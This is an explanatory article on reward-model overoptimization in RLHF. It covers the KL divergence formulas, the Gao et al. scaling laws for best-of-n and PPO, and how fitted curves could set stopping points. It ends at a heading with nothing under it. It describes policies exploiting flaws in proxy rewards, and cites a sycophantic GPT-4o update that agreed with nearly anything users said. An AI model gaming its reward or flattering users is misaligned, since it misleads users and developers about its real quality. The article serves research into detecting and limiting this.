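# Using reward-model overoptimization curves to set KL budgets and stopping points

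## Proxy reward, true reward and the decision when to stop

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and a language model is trained to give answers that score well on that prediction. The prediction only approximates what people want, so training too far against it usually makes the answers worse than they were halfway through. Developers therefore have to decide when to stop. Since 2022, researchers have fitted curves to this rise and fall in answer quality, and such a curve might, in principle, give the stopping point before the run begins.

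### From preference pairs to a policy

Many of the later experiments build on the procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they optimized the language model against the reward model. The language model being optimized is called the policy, and the version from before this step is the reference policy.

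A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons, links these numbers to choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, people are predicted to prefer A about 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and experimenters often set it at the reference policy's average score. The reward model's score is the proxy reward.

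There are several ways to optimize against the proxy reward. The simplest is best-of-n, which changes no weights. The reference policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF, does change the weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring answers a little likelier, over and over. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that PPO maximizes

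proxy reward − τ × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

where τ is the penalty weight. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026.

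Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the penalized objective above. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives to answer y. The best possible policy then gives y a probability p(y) proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ). Solve this for the reward, and

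r(y) = τ ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + c

where c depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to one prompt, so c cancels. One can therefore put τ ln(p/p₀) where the reward used to stand and train the policy on the preference pairs directly. A proxy reward still exists in a DPO run, but it sits inside the policy. DPO and its relatives IPO and SLiC go by the name of direct alignment algorithms.

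### KL divergence and its square root

All of these methods move the policy away from the reference policy. The usual measure of how far it moves is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over answers sampled from the policy. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, and a reference policy that gives each of them half the time. Suppose that after optimization the policy gives A 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Smaller shifts come out like this:

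| Share of answer A | KL divergence (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.61 |

If answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0, the average reward equals A's share of the answers. Shifting that share by 20 points produces four times as much KL divergence as shifting it by 10, but only doubles d, the square root of the KL divergence. The average reward therefore rises almost linearly with d.

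Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made the same argument for real policies. For a small change in the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Reward grows in simple proportion, because nobody has yet optimized the starting policy for it and it has no reason to sit at a maximum. Reward should then be proportional to d. In their runs at Anthropic it roughly was, for much of training. (Neither quantity is a distance in the strict sense. Swap the two policies in the 90% example and the KL divergence becomes 0.51.)

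For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated with the formula ln n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats this formula as an upper bound. For PPO, one has to estimate the KL divergence from samples.

### The curve that people rated

Stiennon and colleagues published an early curve of this kind for language models, using human judgments. The models summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers trained PPO policies against an early version of their reward model at a range of penalty weights, then asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization, labelers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with human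 preference.

At the far end of that curve, the overoptimized policy summarized a post whose author had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then complains about negative effects on fitness and ends by begging for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend follow nearly the same template, but they still keep the gist of the posts. This policy's KL divergence from the reference policy was about 250, which for texts this short is more than 5 nats per token. On geometric average, the policy gave each token it wrote over a hundred times the probability that the reference policy would have given it.

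The turn also occurs with proxies that aren't learned. The same researchers used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to optimize ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Human preference peaked sooner than it did with the reward models, and at a much lower level. So the peak's location and height both depend on the proxy.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the textbook. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy scores better on the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal, so checking the proxy score on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the problem. Bai and colleagues found one likely reason. Their reward models were less accurate at predicting which of two answers people preferred when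 both already had high scores, and optimization pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers.

### What someone has to choose

In best-of-n, a developer chooses n. In DPO, the developer chooses a penalty weight τ and a number of training steps. PPO offers the most options: a developer can fix the number of steps, set τ and let the run settle, or set a KL budget, the largest KL divergence that the run may reach. There is no obvious way to convert one of these settings into another. Bai and colleagues set τ to 0.001 and KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than about 0.1 points. They suspected that they could have dropped the penalty, and the length of training determined where their policies stopped. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) instead describes a method that can vary τ during the run to steer the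 policy to a chosen KL divergence. This amounts to a KL budget, but the developer still has to choose its value.

Stopping too early leaves some of the available improvement unused, while stopping too late makes the policy worse even as the proxy reward, often the only measure available during training, keeps rising. A developer can save checkpoints and have people rate them afterwards, but the compute has already been used by then, and the ratings take money and time. Quick checks don't always catch the problem either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that agreed with nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that the benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new model; only some expert testers thought it felt off. As far as the public record shows, nobody has fitted a curve to that run, so it can't show where a peak lay,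 but it does show how healthy a flawed run can look to its developers.

### Cheaper stand-ins for people

Tracing an overoptimization curve with human comparisons is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, mostly to train reward models, and that took thousands of labeler hours. A curve takes many more. With 10,000 comparisons per checkpoint, a win rate near 50% still has a standard error of about half a percentage point. At that precision, a curve with twenty checkpoints would need 200,000 comparisons for a single reward model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid $6 per 1,000 labels from language models and put the price of human labels at 50 times that, so the curve would cost around $60,000. A study of how the curve changes with the size of the reward model would need a curve for each size.

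Bai and colleagues called human tests of successive snapshots slow and expensive, so they tried a cheaper substitute. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The policy trained against the first model, and the second only scored it. The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's score rose above the second's, a sign that the policy was exploiting flaws particular to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. As the researchers pointed out, both models learned from the same labelers and can share the same flaws. The scores may therefore diverge only after people would have begun to object to the policy's outputs.

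Their near-straight line between reward and d also led them to think about forecasting. They conjectured that if the lines for policies of different sizes were parallel, one could train a small policy with RLHF, measure the large one before any training, and estimate where the large one would end up. Even if this worked, it would not be enough to choose a stopping point, because a straight line has no peak. Choosing one requires knowing how the curve bends.

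Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got at the bend by taking people out of the experiment. A large reward model plays their part, and its score, the gold reward, counts as the truth by definition. The design runs as follows:

1. The policy writes pairs of answers, and the gold model marks the one it scores higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons with the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues, and set a tenth aside for testing.
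2. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on these labels. They are the proxies.
3. Best-of-n or PPO optimizes the policy against one proxy.
4. Both models score the answers along the way, which yields proxy reward and gold reward at every value of d.

Measuring true reward now takes only one more pass through a model, so the curves can have as many points as needed. Most later studies use the same design, or at least the scoring part of it. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a way to make reward models more robust, scores best-of-n answers to 300 prompts with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026) tracks gold reward on a tenth of the training samples over 600 steps.

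The drawback of this setup is that a gold model stands in for people. Gao and colleagues listed the gap between labels and what people intend as the main thing their setting leaves out, and they worried that their gold and proxy models, which shared the GPT-3 architecture, might be too similar. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues first simulated labelers with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). Yet it gave qualitatively different results on overoptimization. They reproduced the human pattern only when they used a pool of 13 varied simulated annotators and randomly flipped a quarter of the labels. Gao and colleagues' gold labels contain no such noise, since the higher score always wins, so the general shape of their curves is probably more reliable than the particular KL value at which any curve peaks.

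### The question as a test

When gold reward is readily available, an experiment can answer the question of when to stop. Researchers can fit a curve of gold reward against d on some runs, then use it to predict the value of d at which gold reward will peak in a held-out run and how high that peak will be. Continuing the held-out run past the predicted peak tests both predictions.

A forecast of the peak in gold reward should be scored separately on the peak's height and its location. Gold reward changes little near its maximum, so a developer who stops at a forecast location that is off by a fair margin loses almost no gold reward. But a forecast that gets the location badly wrong is no use for stopping, even if it gets the height right. The difficulty of the forecast also depends on how much the new run differs from earlier ones. A developer planning a run will often have a different reward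 model, fresh preference data or a larger policy, and will want to forecast a curve that has no points yet, which is harder than extending a partly measured one.

The forecast also has to be made before the data used to test it are collected. A formula's close fit to the data used to choose it is not a prediction. Gao and colleagues followed this rule by settling on their best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment out to n = 60,000.

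## Best-of-n: a fit up to 1,000 samples tested at 60,000

Gao and colleagues ran their main best-of-n experiment with a single policy of 1.2 billion parameters. They also trained two reward models smaller than the proxies described above, but dropped them because they did little better than chance. They set the reference policy's average gold reward to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 0.8 is 0.8 standard deviations above the reference policy's average.

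### One pool of samples for every n

Gao and colleagues measured gold reward at a given n with an estimator from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a GPT-3 model that answers questions using a web browser. A simpler method is to run best-of-n many times and average the gold rewards of the selected answers, but at n = 1,000 each run uses up 1,000 answers to produce one gold reward.

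The estimator starts from one pool of N answers per prompt, sorted by proxy reward from the worst (i = 1) to the best (i = N). Imagine picking n of them at random. Answer i wins if it is among the n and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it, which happens with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Averaging the gold rewards with these probabilities as weights gives the expected gold reward of best-of-n. In a pool of four with n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. A different n changes only the weights, so one pool yields every n from 1 to N. A developer who has gold scores for the pool can also look for the peak directly, as HedgeTune, a later method for choosing n, does.

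The estimate gets noisier as n approaches the pool size N. The top answer in the pool has weight n/N, so at n = N the estimate for a prompt depends on a single answer, and only averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. Neighboring points on the curve also share most of their answers, so their errors are correlated and the curve can look smoother than the data justify.

One prompt from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how rough the individual curves are. The proxy had 12 million parameters.

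| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The selected answer was right at best-of-10 but wrong again at best-of-30. Averaging over many prompts smooths out such jumps, but it can't correct a gold model that scores "pothole" above "sponge".

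Without a gold model, Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model trained on a separate part of the data, as Bai and colleagues later did. Its scores predicted human preferences well for n up to 64, but Nakano and colleagues expected the scores to be too optimistic at larger n, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too. With a gold model, Gao and colleagues could test values of n almost a thousand times larger than 64.

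### From n to KL divergence

The KL formula for best-of-n takes only a few lines to derive. Give every answer a rank u, the share of the reference policy's answers that have a lower proxy reward. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and because the reference density is 1, this is also the ratio of the two probabilities. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the selected answers. For those answers ln u averages −1/n, and so

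KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post that explains both the estimator and the formula, describes best-of-n as suitable only for small amounts of optimization. A small amount can be enough, though. The best-of-64 version of WebGPT did better than the version trained with reinforcement learning, with a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats by the formula.

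The derivation assumes that no two draws produce the same answer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and proves that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Its simplest example has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better answer nearly every time, so the KL divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value is already 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing.

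The formula overestimates the KL divergence by an amount that depends on n times the probability that the reference policy gives to the selected answer. The formula is nearly exact when this product is far below 1, but the gap grows without limit as the product rises far above 1. With Google's Gemma 9B model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already clearly too high at n of about 20. Beirami and colleagues propose a replacement that needs only n and the selected answer's probability, and it tracked the true KL divergence closely in their examples. Long free-form answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is probably close for most of the prompts in Gao and colleagues' experiment, though not for riddles with one-word solutions.

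The difference between the formula's value and the true KL divergence doesn't matter for choosing n. The formula gives each n a fixed KL value, so a peak "at 4 nats" means n = 147 whatever the true KL divergence is. The difference matters when a developer uses 4 nats as the KL budget for something else, such as a PPO run or a policy with shorter and more repetitive answers. The true KL divergence at the best-of-n peak may have been lower than 4 nats, in which case the new budget is too large.

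### The curve and its test

For gold reward under best-of-n, Gao and colleagues settled on

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. Dividing both sides by d gives a straight line, R/d = α − βd, so you can plot a few measured points and check by eye whether the form is reasonable.

The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, which end at about 6 nats. Their later run up to n = 60,000 reaches about 10 nats. To test the form, they fitted α and β only to the points below 6 nats and compared the extended curves with the new data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the version published in 2023 that they chose the form of the PPO formula after seeing all the data, so they had no new data on which to test it.

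The researchers describe their formulas as accurate and plot the extended curves against the measurements, but give no error figure. They also mention visually similar results on WebGPT's task. Later work still starts from this shape, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarize in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* as a rise in proportion to d followed by a decline.

However, the experiment is a weaker test of forecasting a stopping point than the jump from 1,000 to 60,000 samples suggests. That jump raises d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The policy and proxies stayed the same, so the researchers were extending curves they had already mostly measured. For any proxy whose gold reward had peaked before 6 nats, the new data tested how fast gold reward falls, not where it peaks. Gao and colleagues don't directly compare predicted and observed peak locations.

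The formula is also purely empirical. Random error in the proxy can explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it can't explain the bend. Suppose proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of every gain in proxy reward is then a gain in gold reward, so gold reward keeps rising as proxy reward does. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute β mostly to answers unlike those on which the reward model trained, where its scores no longer track quality. In an online discussion, they accepted that the boundary between the two effects is blurry outside simple cases like this one. If they are broadly right, forecasting from small n is inherently hard, because the answers that cause the bend are rare and turn up mainly at large n.

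A developer might also want to forecast the curve for an untried reward model. This may be possible, because both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and β fell as the proxies grew. One could fit curves for several small reward models and extrapolate α and β to a larger one. Gao and colleagues present predicted peak gold rewards for different sizes, but they don't report leaving one size out of the fit and then predicting it.

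Such a forecast is uncertain for two reasons. First, a falling straight line eventually reaches zero, and the predicted peak goes to infinity as β approaches zero, so the trend must break somewhere. Second, the published version warns that the synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so its β may well be too low, and a trend that relies on it would then put the peak too late.

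### Location and height of the peak

The slope of R(d) is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d* = α/(2β)

This is the location of the peak. Putting it back into the formula gives the height:

R(d*) = α²/(4β)

The caption of Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maximum gold scores instead gives α/(2β), which is the location of the maximum rather than its value. The error appears in both the 2022 preprint and the published version. The caption doesn't show whether the error affects the plotted values, but copying its expression would give the wrong maximum score.

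If the fit gives α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the predicted peak is at d* = 2, which is 4 nats, or n of about 147, and its height is 0.8. (The caption's expression would make the height 2.) If β is really 0.22, the true peak is at d* = 1.82, which is 3.3 nats, or n of about 73, so an error of 10% in one coefficient has doubled the recommended number of samples. But a developer who stops at 147 still gets a gold reward of 0.720, which is 1% below the maximum of 0.727.

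Under the quadratic formula, stopping at d instead of d* loses a share (d/d* − 1)² of the attainable gain. For a true peak at n = 147:

| Samples n (rounded) | KL (nats) | d/d* | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 34 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 68 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 343 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 862 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 4% |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 25% |

Any n from 34 to 862 gives a result within 4% of the best. Best-of-68 and best-of-343 both fall 1% short, but best-of-343 takes five times as much compute to generate. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore err toward a smaller n, and might reasonably choose 34 even if the forecast peak of 147 is exactly right.

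The estimated location of the peak becomes more sensitive to errors in β as reward models get better. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.133, the peak is at 9 nats, where n is about 22,000. If the true β is 10% higher, the best n drops to about 4,600, so the forecast is off by a factor of nearly five instead of two. The loss from following the forecast is still 1%.

These examples change β by hand, but in practice the error comes from noisy measurements. Suppose a developer measures gold reward only at n = 4 and n = 16, where the true coefficients, again 0.8 and 0.2, give 0.511 and 0.717. If the measurement at n = 16 is 0.02 too high, the fitted curve peaks at n of about 420; if it is 0.02 too low, the curve peaks at about 72. The forecast peak reward is 9% too high in the first case and 7% too low in the second. Stopping at the forecast n still loses at most 1.5% of the gain.

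Quite poor data might therefore give a usable stopping point, as long as the quadratic form holds. If the real curve bends more sharply after n = 16 than the formula allows, these loss figures no longer apply, and two points aren't enough to detect that. In this example, best-of-16 already reaches 90% of the peak, so extrapolating can gain at most the remaining 10%.

Going past the peak is less alarming for best-of-n when the proxy is good, because it takes so many samples to lose the whole gain in gold reward. By the formula, gold reward falls back to the reference policy's level at twice d*, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For a peak at 4 nats, that is 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. With a poor proxy that peaks at 1 nat, gold reward is back to the reference level at 4 nats, or n = 147.

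### Extrapolating from the tail of the reward distribution

Gao and colleagues had more trouble forecasting proxy reward than gold reward. A straight line in d fitted proxy reward poorly, and their curves systematically underestimated it at high KL divergence. Work from 2026 instead forecasts the maximized score from the upper tail of its distribution for a single prompt.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, start with a small number of scored answers. They fit the upper end of a normal distribution to the top tenth of the scores, then calculate the average maximum of a much larger number of draws from that distribution. They ignore the other scores because ordinary answers are almost never the highest-scoring when n is large. In two examples with 5,000 scores each, from attempts at a competition mathematics problem,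 a normal curve had an R² of 0.996 and 0.999 when fitted to the top fifth of the scores, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 when fitted to all of them.

If the tail is normal, the forecast error grows no faster than √(ln n / m), where m is the number of answers scored at the start. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 then raises the error bound by only about a quarter. Li and colleagues use these forecasts to pick the most promising partial solutions and spend the remaining samples on them. In one comparison, they matched the total reward of best-of-1,000 with half the samples.

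The forecast can't provide a stopping point, however, because the average maximum of n scores never falls as n grows. Li and colleagues also forecast proxy reward rather than gold reward. They treat the reward model as an oracle, leave its errors to future work, and measure success by total reward, even though every problem in their tests has a checkable answer.

To get a peak from the tails, one has to bring in a separate notion of truth. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, do this for problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers with mean μw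 and standard deviation σw. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later falls toward zero, because the most extreme scores increasingly belong to incorrect answers. The incorrect side catches up at roughly

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

Yano and colleagues note that this gives the scale of the turnover, not the exact n with the highest accuracy. It is also about as sensitive to its inputs as the peak location in the quadratic formula. When the means differ by 1, n* is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3, and about 100 if they differ by 0.33.

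When a system answers a new problem, nobody knows which sampled answers are correct. Yano and colleagues therefore fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the unlabeled scores, treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stop sampling early if the other group has the larger spread and n* falls below the planned number of samples. This avoids the expense of gold scores, but it assumes that the reward model gives correct answers higher scores on average, and that the two groups are correct and incorrect answers rather than, say, long and short ones. A developer can check those assumptions only on problems with known answers.

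## PPO: how the curve changes with reward model, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues also optimized their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, against proxies of the same sizes. They left out the KL penalty in all but one set of runs and mostly kept default training settings, warning that other settings might give different trends. Gold reward again rose and then fell, but this took far more KL divergence than under best-of-n. The curve also bent more gradually and needed a different formula.

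### A logarithm in place of the straight line

For PPO, the researchers settled on

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

With PPO, R/d falls linearly with the logarithm of d, not with d itself as in best-of-n, so going from d = 1 to d = 2 lowers R/d by as much as going from 5 to 10. The coefficients have the same names in both formulas, but values fitted to best-of-n can't be used for PPO.

The formula's slope, α − β − β ln d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, whereas a real policy's first small step should bring a finite gain per unit of d. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably doesn't hold near d = 0. This has little effect at larger d. With α = 1 and β = 1/3, the slope is 0.67 at d = 1 and only 2.2 at d = 0.01, so a developer fitting the curve can leave out the first few points.

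Looking for a better-behaved formula, the researchers tried d(α − β ln(1 + d)), which has slope α at d = 0, but it extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has three coefficients, and it fit best with small values of γ. For small γ, d^γ is close to 1 + γ ln d, so the power law is close to the logarithmic formula. With γ = 1 it is the best-of-n formula, so a single family covers both best-of-n and PPO.

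Gao and colleagues also fitted the logarithmic formula to the low-KL part of their PPO runs and extrapolated it to the rest. Because they chose the formula after seeing the complete runs, the extrapolation checks the formula's shape but is not a forecast.

### Where the peak lies

The slope is zero where ln d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β ln d* equals β, which gives the height:

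R(d*) = βd*

With α = 1 and β = 1/3, the peak is at d* = 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a height of 2.46. If β is really 0.30, the peak is at d* = 10.3, or about 106 nats, with a height of 3.09. The 10% error in β therefore roughly halves the KL budget. In the best-of-n formula, the same error moves the peak's KL divergence by less than a quarter.

The peak's location is so sensitive to α/β because the curve flattens slowly. Each doubling of d lowers the slope by β ln 2. With β = 1/3, the slope is 0.67 at d = 1 and falls by 0.23 per doubling, so it reaches zero after 2.9 doublings. With β = 0.30, the slope starts at 0.70 and falls by 0.21 per doubling, so it reaches zero after 3.4 doublings. The difference is only about half a doubling of d, but it roughly doubles the KL budget because KL divergence is the square of d.

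The loss from stopping in the wrong place is much smaller. A developer who stops at 55 nats when the true peak is at 106 gets a gold reward of 2.96, less than 5% below the maximum. Stopping at x times d* gives a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the maximum, whatever the values of α and β.

| KL at the stopping point, relative to KL at the peak | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 32% |
| 1/4 | 15% |
| 1/2 | 5% |
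| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 7.4 | 100% |

A forecast that is off by a factor of two in KL divergence is still usable. If the peak lies between 55 and 220 nats, stopping at 110 loses at most 8%. When the uncertainty is larger, it is better to aim low, because stopping at four times the right KL divergence loses more than twice as much as stopping at a quarter of it.

The forecast height is more sensitive to error. In the example, the developer expects a maximum of 2.46, but the true maximum is 3.09, so the forecast is 20% too low. This matters when a developer uses the forecast to decide whether a run is worth its compute or which of two reward models to use.

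It is also hard to predict where the peak will be from the early part of a run. The curves for β = 1/3 and β = 0.30 peak at 55 and 106 nats, but they differ by only 3% at 4 nats and 9% at 16 nats. To tell them apart after the first 4 nats, a developer would have to measure gold reward to well within 3%, and the formula would have to be just as accurate.

### Reward model size

In the runs that varied reward model size, every proxy trained on 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that they could hold α constant across all proxy sizes, so they only had to predict β. It fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, as it did under best-of-n.

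This is encouraging for forecasting, since one smooth trend is easier to extend than two. At d = 1, or 1 nat of KL, the logarithm is zero and R equals α, so all the fitted curves pass through the same point and separate afterwards. According to these fits, a better reward model gives hardly any advantage early in the run, but the policy can keep improving for longer.

The difficulty is that β sits in an exponent. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and that each tenfold increase in reward model size lowers β by 0.05:

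| β | KL at the peak (nats) | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.35 | 41 | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 |

β changes in equal steps, but the KL divergence at the peak doubles at the first step and almost quadruples at the last. Extrapolating from the first three rows to the fourth is therefore sensitive to small errors in β. An estimate of 0.26 instead of 0.25 would put the peak at 297 nats instead of 403. According to the table of losses, this error would lose only about 1%, so the trend may still be good enough for setting a KL budget. Gao and colleagues didn't test this extrapolation, and their plot of predicted peaks for different reward model sizes covers only best-of-n.

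### Preference data, and validation loss as a shortcut

The researchers varied the number of preference comparisons while holding the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β didn't change as regularly with data as they did with reward model size. Aouad and colleagues later fitted a more regular relationship, but for the height of the peak under best-of-n. A developer who plans to double the preference data can therefore expect a later and higher peak under PPO, but the PPO experiments don't give a formula for how much later.

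Below a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A model that always gives even odds has a validation loss (the error of its predicted probabilities on held-out pairs) of 0.693. Averaged over reward model sizes, training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave 0.684 and no change in gold reward, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantial improvement in gold reward, so the models lacked data rather than training steps. Larger models improved faster above the threshold but didn't cross it much earlier, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to this setup.

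Gao and colleagues also suspected that reward model size and data might matter only through their joint effect on validation loss. If so, two reward models with equal loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more comparisons. This would be very useful for forecasting, because developers already measure validation loss before optimizing. The evidence is a scatter plot of validation loss against gold reward at best-of-1,000, and they call it weak.

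Later results make the shortcut look worse. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. Their validation losses differed slightly, but under best-of-n the model with the highest loss didn't overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. Within each group, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out data was at most 1.2 percentage points. Once RLHF had shifted the policy's answers, the models disagreed much more about which answers were good, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

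*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely a proxy's accuracy tracks the share of attainable gold reward the policy gains, using a more varied set of reward models. The team trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n but 0.61 for PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, similarly reports that reward models built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on unrelated prompts, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged in PPO.

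Gao and colleagues' proxies spanned a thousandfold range of sizes, and across that range a lower loss probably goes with a later peak. Loss is a poor guide to which of two reward models of the same size will peak later. The seed experiment also limits how well size and data alone can predict the curve, since five models with the same size and data still produced different curves.

### Policy size

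A large policy is the expensive part of RLHF, so it would be useful if gold reward peaked at the same KL divergence for a small one. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, training each against proxy reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

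This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger policy might find the proxy's flaws sooner. They suggest this may be because RLHF resembles Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the starting belief, and a larger policy differs only in starting out as a better model of the human-written demonstrations.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes differing by a factor of five can't establish a trend, and later experiments, including those in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), found that policy size does affect the peak. If the result did hold in general, a developer could find the peak with a small policy and use the same KL budget for a large one. The height of the peak wouldn't transfer. The number of training steps wouldn't either, because the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far from its reference policy after the same number of steps.

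### What a KL penalty changes

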